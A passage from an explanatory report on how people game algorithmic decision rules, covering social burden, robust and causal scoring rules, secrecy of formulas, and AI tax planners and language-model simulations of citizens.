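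| 60 | 100 | 70 | accepted | pay $100, accepted |
| 80 | 100 | 90 | accepted | accepted |

A pass mark of 50 would lead to the right decision for 80% of applicants if nobody could buy coaching, but for only 70% when coaching is available. The office can get back to 80% by raising the mark to 70, but then 70 qualified people have to pay $100 each for coaching, even though their uncoached scores already showed they were qualified. Another 30 qualified people, who could have paid to get in under the old mark, are now shut out. The social burden rises from $30 to $105. A pass mark of 66 would be just as accurate with a burden of $83, so the office should at least avoid setting the mark higher than accuracy requires.

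Milli and colleagues proved that this trade-off between accuracy and burden is general when applicants have to pay more to look more likely to qualify. Once applicants respond, any rule that is more accurate than the one that would be best if everyone were honest also imposes a higher burden. An authority that sets its rule first and cares only about accuracy chooses the threshold with the highest burden of all those worth considering. That threshold is a Nash equilibrium, but so are some lower ones. Milli and colleagues recommend a compromise between accuracy and burden in many cases. After a disaster, for example, people who need aid may be least able to pay for proof that they need it, but fraud uses up aid that others need.

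The burden can also differ between groups. Milli and colleagues studied 301,536 American credit scores and found that black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. If gaining a point is equally hard for everyone, a higher threshold for loans widens the gap in burden between the two groups. The scores are real, but the researchers assumed, rather than measured, how hard it is to gain a point.

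Groups with identical scores also bear unequal burdens if one pays more for each point. In the licence example, a group that pays $15 a point has a burden $15 higher than the other groups' at a pass mark of 50 and $52.50 higher at 70.

### When help makes its recipients worse off

An authority that must apply one rule to everyone faces a further problem when manipulation is easier for some groups than for others. In *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) found that even when the authority knows how hard manipulation is for each group, its best rule accepts some unqualified people from the group that finds it easier and rejects some qualified people from the other.

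Suppose everyone with an honest score of at least 50 is qualified for a place on a training course, and a place is worth $200. City applicants can buy coaching for $10 a point, so they will pay for up to 20 points. Rural applicants have to travel for it and pay $40 a point, so they will pay for at most 5. A pass mark of 70 would select exactly the qualified city applicants, and a pass mark of 55 would do the same for rural applicants. If the pass mark is 60 for everyone, unqualified city applicants with honest scores in the 40s get in, and qualified rural applicants with honest scores from 50 to 54 do not.

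The authority might respond by subsidising coaching for rural applicants. Hu and colleagues proved that such a subsidy sometimes helps only the authority and leaves both groups worse off, including the one that receives it.

A small version of the course example shows how this can happen. Besides some city applicants who score 90 and always get in, there are three kinds of applicants:

- 100 qualified rural applicants with honest scores of 55
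- 50 unqualified rural applicants with scores of 49
- 50 unqualified city applicants with scores of 40

The office uses the lowest pass mark that minimizes its mistakes. Without a subsidy, that mark is 55. The qualified rural applicants get in without coaching and each gain $200. The unqualified city applicants each pay $150 for coaching that adds 15 points, get in and gain a net $50. To keep them out, the office would need a mark of 61, but then it would also reject the 100 qualified rural applicants, who can reach only 60.

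Now the office pays half the cost of rural coaching. Rural applicants can add 10 points, so the office can raise the mark to 61 without losing the qualified ones. Those qualified applicants each pay $120 for 6 points, and their gain falls from $200 to $80. The city applicants can no longer get in, so they lose their $50, and the unqualified rural applicants still can't reach the mark. The office makes no mistakes and spends $12,000 on subsidies, which is worthwhile if each mistaken admission would have cost it more than $240.

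The subsidy harms its recipients because the office raises the mark when they can afford to buy more points. If the office had promised to leave the mark at 55, qualified rural applicants would have lost nothing, but the 50 unqualified ones would have used the subsidy to get in. If nobody could buy points, a mark of 50 would select the right people at no cost to anyone. Hu and colleagues report that in many such cases both groups and the authority would prefer no manipulation.

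### Accurate forecasts of a bad outcome

In the examples so far, each person's result depends only on their own data and the rule. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2025) studies people whose results also depend on one another, in a game called the collective risk dilemma.

Suppose a village of 100 households needs at least 50 of them to help build a flood wall. Each household has $100, and helping costs $20. If too few help, there is a 40% chance that a flood will take everyone's $100. A household that cares only about its own money will help only if exactly 49 others are going to, because its help then decides whether the wall gets built.

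An authority publishes a forecast of which households will help build a wall, and everyone believes it. If the forecast names 60 households, every household concludes that the wall will be built without its help, so nobody helps. The authority retrains and forecasts that nobody will help. Every household then believes the wall is hopeless and doesn't help, so the forecast is right from then on.

A forecast that names exactly 50 households is also always right. Those 50 help because each knows that its help is essential, and the rest stay at home because they know they aren't needed. Households then have $90 on average, compared with an expected $60 if nobody helps. But retraining leads to this outcome only if the first forecast names exactly 50 households. If it names 49, the 51 households not named all decide to help. The next forecast names those 51, and then nobody helps. If the first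 forecast is equally likely to name any number of households from 0 to 100, the wall gets built in the long run only about 1% of the time.

Góis and colleagues proved that in this kind of game, retraining for accuracy settles within two steps, and that the probability that nobody ends up cooperating approaches 1 as the population grows. The proof assumes that everyone belongs to one group and trusts the forecast completely. Real villagers might talk to each other and agree on who will help.

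In simulated networks of 20 people, trust in the forecasts depended on how accurate past forecasts had been. Forecasters trained for accuracy produced very little cooperation unless success required only about 20% or 30% of people to cooperate. Forecasters trained to increase welfare did better but were less accurate, and training them relied on knowledge of how people make decisions. In some networks, no accurate forecast leads to success for everyone.

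### When changing people is the purpose

Defenders of such authorities can reply that governments make rules to change what people do. Inspections are meant to deter fraud, and exams are meant to make people study. Krueger and colleagues accept that some influence is desirable, and give the example of a system that warns drivers of imminent collisions. The drivers brake and avoid the collisions, so the warnings make the system's own predictions false. The system has still succeeded, because its purpose was to prevent crashes. This defense does not apply to a news service that changes its readers' interests when it was meant to predict them.

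An authority cannot tell good influence from bad by its prediction error. If inspections reduce false returns from 90% to 50%, the average squared error of an accurate forecast rises from 0.09 to 0.25, so an office judged by its error would appear to be doing worse. At the employment office, helping people intensively and abandoning them both reduce the error, and the office can tell which is better only by counting how many people are in work. An authority therefore needs a goal that would be worth pursuing even if nobody made predictions, such as reducing fraud or getting more people into work.

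The authority also has to count what people pay to help it reach its goal. If coaching for a licence taught applicants to do the job, unqualified applicants would gain real skills for their money, but qualified applicants would still be paying to prove they had those skills already.

An authority can avoid harmful steering without keeping people as they are. Krueger and colleagues distinguish between removing a system's incentive to change people's preferences and giving it an incentive to preserve them. They often prefer removing the incentive, because people should remain free to change their minds in response to good arguments or evidence.

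Góis and colleagues describe a debate among philosophers over whether to judge a predictive model by its consequences. Choosing a model this way requires moral judgments, such as how to weigh individual freedom against public health. Aiming only for stable, accurate forecasts does not avoid such judgments. Two forecasts for the village were equally accurate, and an authority that looked only at accuracy would almost always end up with the one that left the village without a wall.

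## Rules designed to withstand gaming, and whether they can be made public

An authority that expects people to game its rule can estimate how much they will change each thing it measures, then choose the rule that will be most accurate after those changes. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2023), in *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, call such a rule "strategy-robust". They built several from experimental data and tested them on people who could see exactly how the rules worked.

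### Fitting a rule to the behaviour it will cause

Ordinary regression chooses a weight β and a constant α so that the predictions α + βx fit the behaviour x in past records. But once the rule applies, people no longer behave as they did in those records. In the cost model from the hidden sheep example, someone whose natural behaviour is x₀ shifts it by β/c, where c measures how hard the behaviour is to change. The strategy-robust rule therefore minimises the average of

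(y − α − β(x₀ + β/c))²

where y is the decision the authority would make if it knew the person's true situation. Ordinary regression leaves out the β/c. With several behaviours, each has its own weight and its own cost.

Suppose the right decision is 3 times a person's natural behaviour plus some noise, and natural behaviour averages zero with a standard deviation of 1. If c is 1 for everyone, a weight of 3 leads each person to raise their behaviour by 3 units, which adds 9 to every prediction. The authority can subtract 9 from the constant, which makes its predictions as accurate as if nobody had gamed the rule. But each person has put in effort worth 4.5 to get the same prediction they would have had if nobody had gamed it, and anyone who stopped would have their prediction fall by 9.

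Now suppose half the people cannot change the behaviour and the other half find it twice as easy as before. A weight of 3 leads the second half to raise their behaviour by 6 units, which adds 18 to their predictions. The authority's best adjustment to the constant is to subtract 9, which leaves its predictions 9 too low for the first half and 9 too high for the second. This adds 81 to the average squared error. With the strategy-robust weight of 1, gaming adds only 1 to that error, and giving the behaviour too little weight adds 4.

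The authority has to commit to this weight. If it ran an ordinary regression on the data that a weight of 1 produces, it would estimate a weight of 1.5. If it kept retraining on the latest data, it would end up alternating between about 2.6 and 0.4.

When a rule uses several behaviours, the method often moves weight from those that are easy to change to those that are hard. In the simulation where the retrained policymaker never settled, ordinary regression relied almost entirely on the first of three behaviours, while the robust weights were 0.50, 0.54 and −0.10. The robust rule had a squared error of 9.2 on untouched data, far worse than the regression's. Once people responded, its error fell to 1.9, while the regression's rose sharply. The 1.9 figure assumes that the authority knows how hard each person in its training data finds each change. The error rose to 3.4 when the authority knew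 only how this difficulty varied across the population, and to 10.8 when it believed all changes were twice as hard as they were and ignored links between behaviours.

A simpler defence is to drop every behaviour that people can easily change, but this also discards information. In the researchers' Kenyan data, a phone's average battery level was among the best predictors and among the easiest to manipulate. In their simulations, this defence sometimes removed so many useful predictors that accuracy fell.

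### Testing the rules on phone users in Kenya

Many Kenyans borrow small sums through apps that use their phone data to predict whether they will repay. About 27% of adults had such a loan outstanding around the time of the experiment. Borrowers have good reason to work out what the lenders look for. Björkegren and colleagues cite a press report about a fraudster who studied one lender's approvals for months with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in a day.

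Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid people for using their phones like someone with a certain characteristic, such as a high income. The Busara Center for Behavioral Economics in Nairobi recruited 1,557 adults with smartphones for the study. Participants agreed to keep an app on their phones for about 16 weeks. It recorded when they made calls and sent texts, which apps they used, where they were and how they charged their phones. The researchers derived more than 1,000 measures of behaviour from these records. Each week the app offered a "challenge", and participants received their winnings by mobile money.

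In control weeks, payment did not depend on what people did, so the researchers could observe their natural behaviour. In other weeks, the app paid each person for one behaviour at a randomly chosen rate. One challenge paid 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call, up to 250 shillings. Because the rates were random, the researchers could attribute differences in behaviour to the rates and work out how hard each behaviour was to change.

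Each extra cent per text led people to send about 25 more texts a week, while an extra cent per person called during working hours led them to call only 0.5 more people. Incoming calls were harder to change than outgoing ones, and day-to-day variation in texting was harder to change than the number of texts. People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it about twice as easy to change their behaviour as those at the 10th.

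The researchers then fitted two rules for each characteristic, one standard and one robust, each using at most three behaviours. The table shows how many US cents each rule for income added to or subtracted from a person's payment.

| Behaviour | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Each text sent | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Each text received | +0.065 | 0 |
| Each text sent or received in the evening | 0 | −0.121 |
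| Each call made | +0.625 | +0.542 |

In the last part of the study, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app guessed that they had a high income. The researchers randomly assigned them to the standard or the robust rule, and either showed them the rule or kept it secret. Those given a secret rule knew only what the app was trying to guess. The others saw the formula and a calculator with sliders that showed what they would earn for different behaviour. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026), a later version of the study, reports that focus groups had struggled with decimals. The app therefore rounded the weights and used phrases such as "plus 5 Ksh. for every 10 calls you make".

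The researchers compared what each rule paid people with what it should have paid them given their true characteristics. When people could see the rule for income, the typical error was $3.68 for the standard rule and $3.48 for the robust one, which is 5% lower. When the rules were secret, the errors were almost equal, at $3.55 for the standard rule and $3.53 for the robust one. Across all the characteristics they tested, the robust rules' error was 12% lower when the rules were public and 1% lower when they were secret.

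### What disclosure cost

In the 2023 version of the study, disclosure made the standard rules 17% less accurate on average and the robust rules 6% less accurate. These figures replace the 23% and 8% that Björkegren and colleagues reported in 2020. The effect varied widely between characteristics. For income and intelligence alone, disclosure increased the standard rules' error by 3% and did not increase the robust rules' error.

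An authority deciding whether to publish its rule would compare a secret standard rule with a public robust one. For income and intelligence together, the typical error was $4.22 with the secret standard rule and $4.19 with the public robust rule, so publishing did not reduce accuracy. Across all characteristics, the researchers estimated the loss from publishing at less than 8%.

These results are encouraging but rest on weak predictions. Phone use explained only about 3% of the differences in income, so none of the rules could lose much accuracy. The comparison of the two public rules for income used only 90 weekly observations of one and 74 of the other. People who saw the standard formula made about 14 more calls a week, with a standard error of 8.

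The experiment also gave people little chance to learn from one another. They faced different challenges from week to week, and only 3% of their calls and texts were with other participants. In a permanent programme, people could copy successful neighbours or pay someone for advice. The experiment measured how people responded to a formula within a week, so it may understate the harm disclosure would do after several years.

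Measuring costs this way is also expensive, because it requires paying people to change their behaviour. Björkegren and colleagues therefore asked 171 people, including academics, Busara staff and online workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to the payments. The predictions had a correlation of 0.30 with the measured costs. The researchers also simulated rules based on such survey estimates. The rule for income achieved about four fifths of the improvement that measured costs made possible, but the rule for intelligence achieved none.

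### The case for secrecy and its limits

Many authorities argue that they must keep their rules secret. The US Internal Revenue Service uses a formula to score tax returns for audit, and it discloses neither the formula nor the scores. *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2019) traces the reasoning to the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt's argument that if everyone knows which taxpayers auditors concentrate on, the rest can cheat more safely. American freedom of information law exempts details of law enforcement methods if releasing them could help people evade the law. Some agencies stretch the argument much further. A police spokesperson in Baltimore County declined to disclose even the legal requirements for using a phone-tracking device, saying they might reveal how the police used it.

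Colombia's experience supports the agencies, since the manipulation of poverty scores became widespread after officials learned the formula. But Cofone and Strandburg argue that disclosure does harm in fewer cases than agencies suggest. They propose three tests:

- How closely does what the rule measures follow what the authority really wants to know?
- How easily can people change it?
- Would the change lead to a wrong decision?

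Cofone and Strandburg apply the tests to an imaginary parole algorithm. It uses a prisoner's past arrests, employment, gang membership and behaviour in prison to predict rearrest, as a proxy for the risk of a violent crime. Prisoners cannot change their past arrests, but they can behave better in prison, and if this makes them less likely to offend, releasing them is not a mistake. Publishing the choice to predict rearrest creates no opportunity for gaming, because prisoners cannot affect that choice. Yet it may be the most important thing for the public to debate, because an arrest is poor evidence of a violent crime. They conclude that authorities should generally disclose what they predict. Letting people see their own data is usually safe too, since few can alter the databases it comes from, and it helps them correct errors.

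Cofone and Strandburg also argue that complex algorithms are hard to game, because a person would have to understand the formula and change many things at once. But a formula too complicated to game may also be too complicated for the public to check, which weakens this argument for disclosure. A determined person can also work out a secret rule by testing it, as the fraudster with 30 SIM cards did. The claim that people rarely control the data does not hold for programmes like Colombia's, where local officials who wanted low scores entered the answers themselves.

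Successful gaming can also do more damage to an algorithm than to a human decision-maker. An interviewer may notice that every applicant has started wearing a suit and stop giving credit for it. An algorithm keeps giving the credit until somebody changes the algorithm, and the same trick works in every case it decides. Cofone and Strandburg accept this point, but they think complexity usually outweighs it.

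Cofone and Strandburg build on *The Algorithm Game*, a 2018 article by the legal scholars Jane Bambauer and Tal Zarsky. Bambauer and Zarsky list four ways to game a rule and stress that the designers of algorithms act strategically too. For example, a restaurant owner facing a tax audit might record every sale only in weeks when inspectors are nearby (avoidance), split a large deduction into small ones (altered conduct), spread income over several accounts to make it hard to trace (obfuscation) or invent receipts (false reporting). The tax office can respond by changing its rule, demanding better evidence or hiding what it looks for.

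Legal penalties make it riskier for the owner to submit false receipts, and an exemption from freedom of information law lets the office choose secrecy. An authority may choose secrecy too readily, because hiding a poor measure is easier than finding a better one. Cofone and Strandburg warn that authorities can exaggerate the threat of gaming for this reason.

Secrecy also does not stop people from responding, because they can act on guesses, as the job applicants who expected an AI assessor did. In Kenya, people who knew only that the app was meant to identify high earners often changed their behaviour in the wrong direction, although the changes were too small to distinguish from chance.

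### Using only the causes of an outcome

When a rule rewards only things that cause the outcome, people's efforts to score well also improve the outcome. In *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026) worked out when such a rule is also the most accurate.

Suppose borrowers repay a loan if their monthly income plus any help from their family comes to at least $1,000. Some families can give $300 and others nothing. The bank sees only income, so it cannot tell which applicants earning between $700 and $1,000 would repay. If it requires an income of $1,000, and applicants are willing and able to earn up to $300 more to get a loan, all of these applicants raise their income to $1,000 and repay. Applicants earning less than $700 cannot reach the threshold and would not have repaid, so the bank makes no mistakes. It still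 makes none if applicants later become willing to earn even more. But if they can add only $100, the bank wrongly rejects people earning between $700 and $900 who have family help.

Now suppose that people with family help are more likely to hold a certificate from an online course, and that the certificate has no effect on their income. A bank that used the certificate would better predict who repaid in its old records. Once applicants knew the bank used it, those without family help would buy certificates instead of earning more, and many would default.

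Góis and colleagues also studied a case in which outcomes depend partly on chance at every income and the bank has only old records to learn from. The relationship between a cause and the outcome stays the same when people change the cause, so the loss from a rule based only on causes is limited. A rule that also uses the certificate has no such limit, because its loss depends on how many people buy one. Ignoring the certificate avoids this risk but gives up real information, and the bank might do better to use it if certificates were hard to obtain.

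In the researchers' simulations, as people became more able to adapt, the best rule gave less weight to the non-causal feature, and eventually none. Rules that used it performed badly when people adapted more than the designer had expected. The researchers chose the causal structure of their simulations, but an actual authority would have to discover which features are causes. Miller and colleagues showed in 2020 that an authority cannot design incentives for improvement without solving this problem. Useful recourse also requires knowing which features are causes, since changing one that isn't will not make a person more qualified.

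In the model, applicants are worse off in the short term when the bank anticipates their response and sets a stricter rule, because it accepts fewer people who have not really qualified. They can still gain in the long run if a wrong acceptance would have hurt them, as when a borrower buys a house and then loses it. This result is more hopeful than the social burden in the licence example, where coaching had no effect on competence.

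A causal rule works only if the authority wants more of the outcome the rule rewards. A bank wants more people to be able to repay loans, but a welfare office does not want more people to be poor. Low earnings are a cause of need, so a grant that depends on them gives people a reason to earn less. If they did, the office's data on their earnings would be accurate, but the grant would have increased poverty.

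### Leaving part of the decision to chance

An authority can also make its rule harder to exploit by deciding some things at random. Suppose a tax office has enough staff to check either the deductions or the cash sales on each return, but not both. If it announces that it will check deductions, people who want to cheat will understate their cash sales. If it instead tosses a coin for each return after people have filed, to choose which to check, every false entry has a 50% chance of discovery. Cheating then loses money on average for anyone whose fine would be larger than the gain. The office can publish the whole procedure, because knowing about the coin toss does not help anyone predict the result.

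Randomising the weights in a formula is less effective. Björkegren and colleagues point out that uncertainty about a linear rule does not change the average behaviour of people who care only about their expected gain. In the sheep example, a household that faces a deduction of either $12 or nothing per sheep, with equal probability, hides three sheep, just as it would if the deduction were always $6. The researchers expect risk-averse people to game an uncertain rule less, because their effort may be wasted. But this depends on the rule. A risk-averse household might hide more sheep under the random deduction, because each hidden sheep protects it against the $12 deduction.

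Like the stable mixtures of rules described earlier, random weights can lead to different decisions for identical people. This is easier to defend for an inspection, which takes some of an honest taxpayer's time, than for a grant that a family depends on.

### Measuring how people respond

All these designs depend on how strongly people respond, and an authority cannot learn this just by comparing its data before and after a rule change. If false returns fall after a tax office raises its inspection rate, the cause could be the inspections or a better economy. The office can check its records against data that nobody has a reason to distort, as the researchers in Colombia did with household surveys. More directly, it can apply slightly different rules to randomly chosen groups at the same time.

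In the first tax office, the share of false returns is 0.6 − 0.5θ at inspection rate θ. The office inspects 40% of returns in most districts and 50% in some chosen at random, and finds false shares of about 40% and 35%. The false share falls 5 points when the inspection rate rises 10 points, so the estimated slope is −0.5. With 10,000 returns in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.63 to −0.37, so the office can be fairly confident that retraining would settle near these rates. With 100 returns in each group, the interval runs from about −1.8 to 0.8, which includes slopes steep enough to make the swings grow. Both intervals assume that the returns are independent, and differences between districts would widen them.

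A smaller change in the rule disturbs fewer people, but its effect is harder to measure. If the trial districts had an inspection rate of 41%, the office would need about 100 times as many returns for the same precision. A larger change has an effect that is easier to measure, but the result may mislead the office if the response is not linear.

*Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to rules with several weights. The authority raises each weight slightly in a separate trial and uses the resulting data to estimate how much the next retrained rule would change. For the tax office, this is the slope of −0.5. In general, it depends on both the population's sensitivity and the curvature of the loss. A rule with 100 weights would need 100 trials in each round, and the method also requires a suitable statistical model of how the data change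 with the rule.

The same estimate shows how errors carry over from one round to the next. A tax office that works from a sample will set its rate slightly wrong, and taxpayers will respond to the wrong rate, which affects the next estimate. If the sampling error is similar every year, a slope of −0.5 eventually makes the typical error in the rate about 15% larger than the error from a single year's sample. A slope of −0.95 makes it more than three times as large.

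Gao and colleagues tested this correction on a simulated lender whose high interest rates drove away safer borrowers. When feedback was strong (a slope of about 0.57 in magnitude), they calculated 95% intervals for the correct rule in a given round. Intervals that ignored errors from earlier rounds contained that rule only 89% of the time, compared with 95% for the corrected ones. The usual 95% interval from fitting the rule just once contained the stable rule, where retraining would end up, in only 4% of runs. The correction made little difference in two other simulations where feedback was weak, one based on school data and one in which a language model learned when to use a slower mode of answering.

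These methods do not give an authority a single value of ε that holds for every possible rule. To calculate an interval for the stable rule, Gao and colleagues have to assume a limit on how strongly people could respond under any rule. Trials at inspection rates of 40% and 50% provide little evidence about what taxpayers would do at 90%.

The method also assumes that people respond fully to each rule before the authority collects its data. A one-year trial would miss most of the effect if a trick spreads slowly from neighbour to neighbour, as hiding sheep did. The tax office could keep the trial districts at their own rate for several years and check whether the difference between the groups keeps growing.

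## From scoring systems to an AI that governs

A tax office that sets one inspection rate is very different from an AI that sets taxes, awards benefits and enforces the law. The experiments closest to such an AI are simulated economies in which a planner learns to set taxes while simulated citizens learn to respond.

### A learning planner and learning workers

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) simulates a small grid world where four or ten workers gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses. Each worker's utility rises with coins and falls with labour, and some workers earn more per house than others. At the start of each simulated tax year, a planner sets the rate for each of seven income brackets, and all workers later receive an equal share of the revenue. The planner's goal is either equality multiplied by total income, or well-being with extra weight on workers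 with low incomes.

Training was unstable because the workers and the planner were both learning by trial and error. Each change in taxes altered which work paid, and the workers' response then altered which taxes worked best. Inexperienced workers made this worse by spending effort on moves that earned nothing. Heavy taxes took much of what they did earn, and some could learn to stop working altogether. A planner that started learning too early fitted its taxes to this behaviour and failed to improve.

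Zheng and colleagues therefore staggered the learning. Workers first practised without taxes, while the cost of labour rose gradually. They then faced random tax rates, initially capped at 10%, according to an earlier preprint (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021). The planner began setting the rates only after about 30 million steps. By then the workers could respond sensibly to almost any rates, so the planner could act as a leader. Welfare still swung widely early in training, but repeated runs of the same economy ended with similar taxes.

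A simulated tax year has 100 steps, so the planner began learning after the equivalent of 300,000 years, and its training lasted about 10 million years. A real government could not train a planner this way on its own citizens.

The standard benchmark is a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which sets tax rates using the distribution of incomes and how strongly incomes respond to tax. In a simple economy where the formula is optimal, the planner learned nearly the same rates. In the grid world with four workers, the planner beat the formula by about 8% on well-being and 12% on equality times income. With ten workers, the gains were 2% and 8.6%.

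High earners also learned to avoid tax by earning a lot one year and little the next. This worked because the planner put its highest rates on middle incomes and lower rates on the incomes just above and below them. Suppose the rate is 60% on income between 40 and 160 coins and zero on the rest. Someone who earns 160 coins in each of two years pays 144 coins in total, but someone who earns 40 and then 280 pays 72. Uneven earnings save nothing when rates rise with income, and the workers did not use this trick under a version of the US tax schedule.

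The workers could not hide any income, so they gamed the taxes by changing when they earned it. The planner's taxes still did better than the formula.

Zheng and colleagues argue that their method avoids the Lucas critique, because the workers adapt to every policy the planner tries. This is true inside the simulation, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the ranking of the tax policies depends on the chosen measure of welfare and on workers responding only in the ways the model allows. Real taxpayers can also move abroad, work for cash or vote. Zheng and colleagues warn against applying their conclusions to real economies.

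### Planners and citizens built from language models

Later researchers replaced these specially trained workers with language models. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulated 100 workers, each with an income drawn from US census data and a short biography, such as that of an entrepreneur who dislikes high taxes. Each worker chose how many hours to work. A planner, run by the same small model (Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters), could move each tax rate by up to 20 percentage points at the start of a tax year. The workers and the planner learned by reading a written record of what they had tried and how well it had worked, with no change to the model's weights.

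The planner achieved much higher welfare when it kept its tax rates unchanged for longer. The table shows this welfare as a share of the best a Stackelberg leader could achieve. The number of tax years follows from the length of each run.

| Steps in a tax year | Tax years in the run | Share of best welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 39 | 62.3% |
| 16 | about 38 | 64.9% |
| 64 | about 31 | 84.9% |
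| 128 | about 47 | 90.0% |
| 256 | about 23 | 90.0% |

Workers needed about 120 steps to adjust to new tax rates, so a planner that revised its rates every eight steps was learning from workers who were still adjusting. This planner had more chances to revise than the one with the longest tax years, so too few revisions does not explain its poor result.

With the seven US tax brackets, the planner's final rates raised welfare by 93% over actual US rates. A version of Saez's approach, tuned by trying many small changes to the rates, raised it by 114%. These results contradict the claim in the paper's abstract that the planner improved on Saez. *TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) simulated 50 households over ten years. Its language-model planner did about as well as the Saez formula and US rates for the first 40 months, then overtook both on equality times average wealth, though inflation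 was higher than under the formula. How a planner compares with the formula evidently depends on the simulated economy and on how carefully researchers tune the formula.

### What simulated citizens cannot show

A simulation can help an authority predict whether retraining will settle, but only if the simulated citizens respond about as strongly as real ones, and language-model agents may respond too weakly. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) put 100 such agents in a simulated Nepalese town with 762 businesses and gave 20 of the agents a cash grant. Thirteen simulated days later, the recipients still held 96.7% of the money. People typically spend between 20% and 50% of a windfall, although such estimates usually cover longer periods.

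The agents were also slow to change prices and wages. When 12 times as many tourists arrived, business revenue rose more than fourfold, but wages hardly changed and businesses adjusted only 0.3% of menu prices. An authority that tested a policy in this town would probably underestimate ε and expect its feedback loop to be more stable than it would be with real people.

The length of the simulation mattered too. After two weeks, the ranking of agents by wealth had a correlation of 0.96 with the starting ranking, but after 26 weeks, in a single long run, the correlation had fallen to 0.75. Stopping at two weeks would have made the ranking look stable when it was changing slowly. Replacing the language model changed every outcome that Regmi and colleagues measured, so some of the results reflect the choice of model.

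*LLM Agents as Social Scientists* (2026) reports a better match with people, with a correlation of 0.915 between simulated and human effect sizes in one line of experiments. It still recommends human participants when the extremes of a distribution matter. The extremes often matter in public programmes, where a few people who are near a cut-off or unusually good at gaming the rules can determine how the data change.

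Matching the average also does not prove that agents respond for the same reasons as people. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) found that agents can reproduce a group's level of cooperation without reproducing how individuals behave. Agents and people who cooperate equally under one rule might therefore respond differently to a new one. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) says that small changes in the wording of a character or the format of its memory can alter a policy conclusion. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) argues that researchers should test for such effects before they draw conclusions.

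Simulations let researchers try policies that no government has tried. *Position* (2026) describes one with 8.4 million agents representing New York. Its designers checked the simulation against census and labour statistics. Those checks cover conditions that have already occurred, so they are weaker evidence that the simulation would be accurate under an unfamiliar kind of government.

### What governments let AI do

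Several governments are moving routine work to AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision. The United Arab Emirates has set an unusually large target. *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the country's Cabinet has approved a plan to transform half of government sectors, services and processes with AI agents within two years. *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026) says the project also covers policy and strategy work and has the motto "Human leads, AI enables". The National's *Dubai launches agentic AI accelerator to transform public-facing government services* (2026) describes a programme to assess hundreds of possible uses in 33 government bodies.

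US states use AI to help process unemployment claims, court cases, prescriptions and permits, according to PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026). The World Economic Forum (2026) assessed 70 government functions and rated half as having high or medium readiness for AI agents. Appointments, document checks and public information scored particularly well.

It is unclear whether any of these systems revises its own rules in response to the behaviour it causes. The UAE could meet its target with agents that apply the same rules for years. Officials could still close the loop by reading the records and rewriting an agent's instructions, but the rules would then change only as fast as the officials worked. *The Agentic State* (2025), a white paper on AI in government, comes much closer to the theory by proposing that governments "retune rules continuously" and produce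 "living laws". A government that adopted this proposal would be retraining its AI on the behaviour of its own citizens.

### One authority that nobody can leave

Citizens can rarely change governments the way bank customers can change banks. This probably makes retraining steadier, because leaving is one of the ways people respond to a rule. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game*, simulated governments that compete for capital. In each period, a government loses capital in proportion to how far its tax rate on capital is above the average. If half a percent leaves for each point above the average, a government that is 10 points above it loses 5% of its capital. Guo and colleagues phased in this movement to steady the training, but a single authority would not face it.

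The evidence is thin, since it consists of a design choice in a simulation. People under a single authority can also still exit in some ways, such as by working for cash or not claiming a benefit.

The loop may also be more likely to settle on a bad outcome when people cannot leave. A lender with harsh rules loses customers to its rivals and can see the loss in its accounts. A government may not notice the same mistake, because it may lose nobody and has no rival to compare its results with.

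### Rules that affect one another

A scoring system usually makes one decision, but a government has many rules, and people's responses to one rule may change the data used for another. In the AI Economist, a higher tax on large incomes led the most skilled worker, who paid it, to buy less wood and stone from the two least skilled workers. Their incomes fell, even though they earned too little to pay the tax.

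Such effects also make it hard to estimate how strongly income responds to taxes. A standard regression on the simulated tax records put this response, called the elasticity of income, at about 0.87, but Saez's formula worked best in this economy with a value of about 3. Zheng and colleagues attribute much of the gap to workers' effects on one another.

Links between rules can also make two stable loops unstable together. Suppose a tax office and a benefits office each set their inspection rate to last year's share of false returns or claims. In each office, 10 more points of inspection remove 6 points of cheating. But some of the deterred cheats move to the other office, where they add 5 points. The share of cheating at either office is then

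0.44 − 0.6 × (its own inspection rate) + 0.5 × (the other office's rate)

If both offices inspect 40%, both find 40% false and have no reason to change. Each office's rate would settle if the other's stayed fixed, because its slope is only −0.6. But if the tax office starts at 45% and the benefits office at 35%, they inspect 34.5% and 45.5% the next year, then 46.05% and 33.95% the year after. Each office pushes cheats towards the other just as the other inspects less, and the gap between their rates grows by a tenth every year.

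The swings would die out if the two offices took turns, each revising its rate every second year. A single authority could arrange this more easily than two rival departments. An AI that revised all its rules at once would have the opposite effect. A simulated economy and simple arithmetic therefore suggest that links between rules make instability more likely, but no comparable measurement of a real government's rules shows how strong those links are.

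### Citizens with AI assistants

Many people cannot work out a rule or find the easiest way to satisfy it. An AI assistant could do both for them. If it halved the effort of hiding sheep in the earlier welfare example, each household would hide twice as many.

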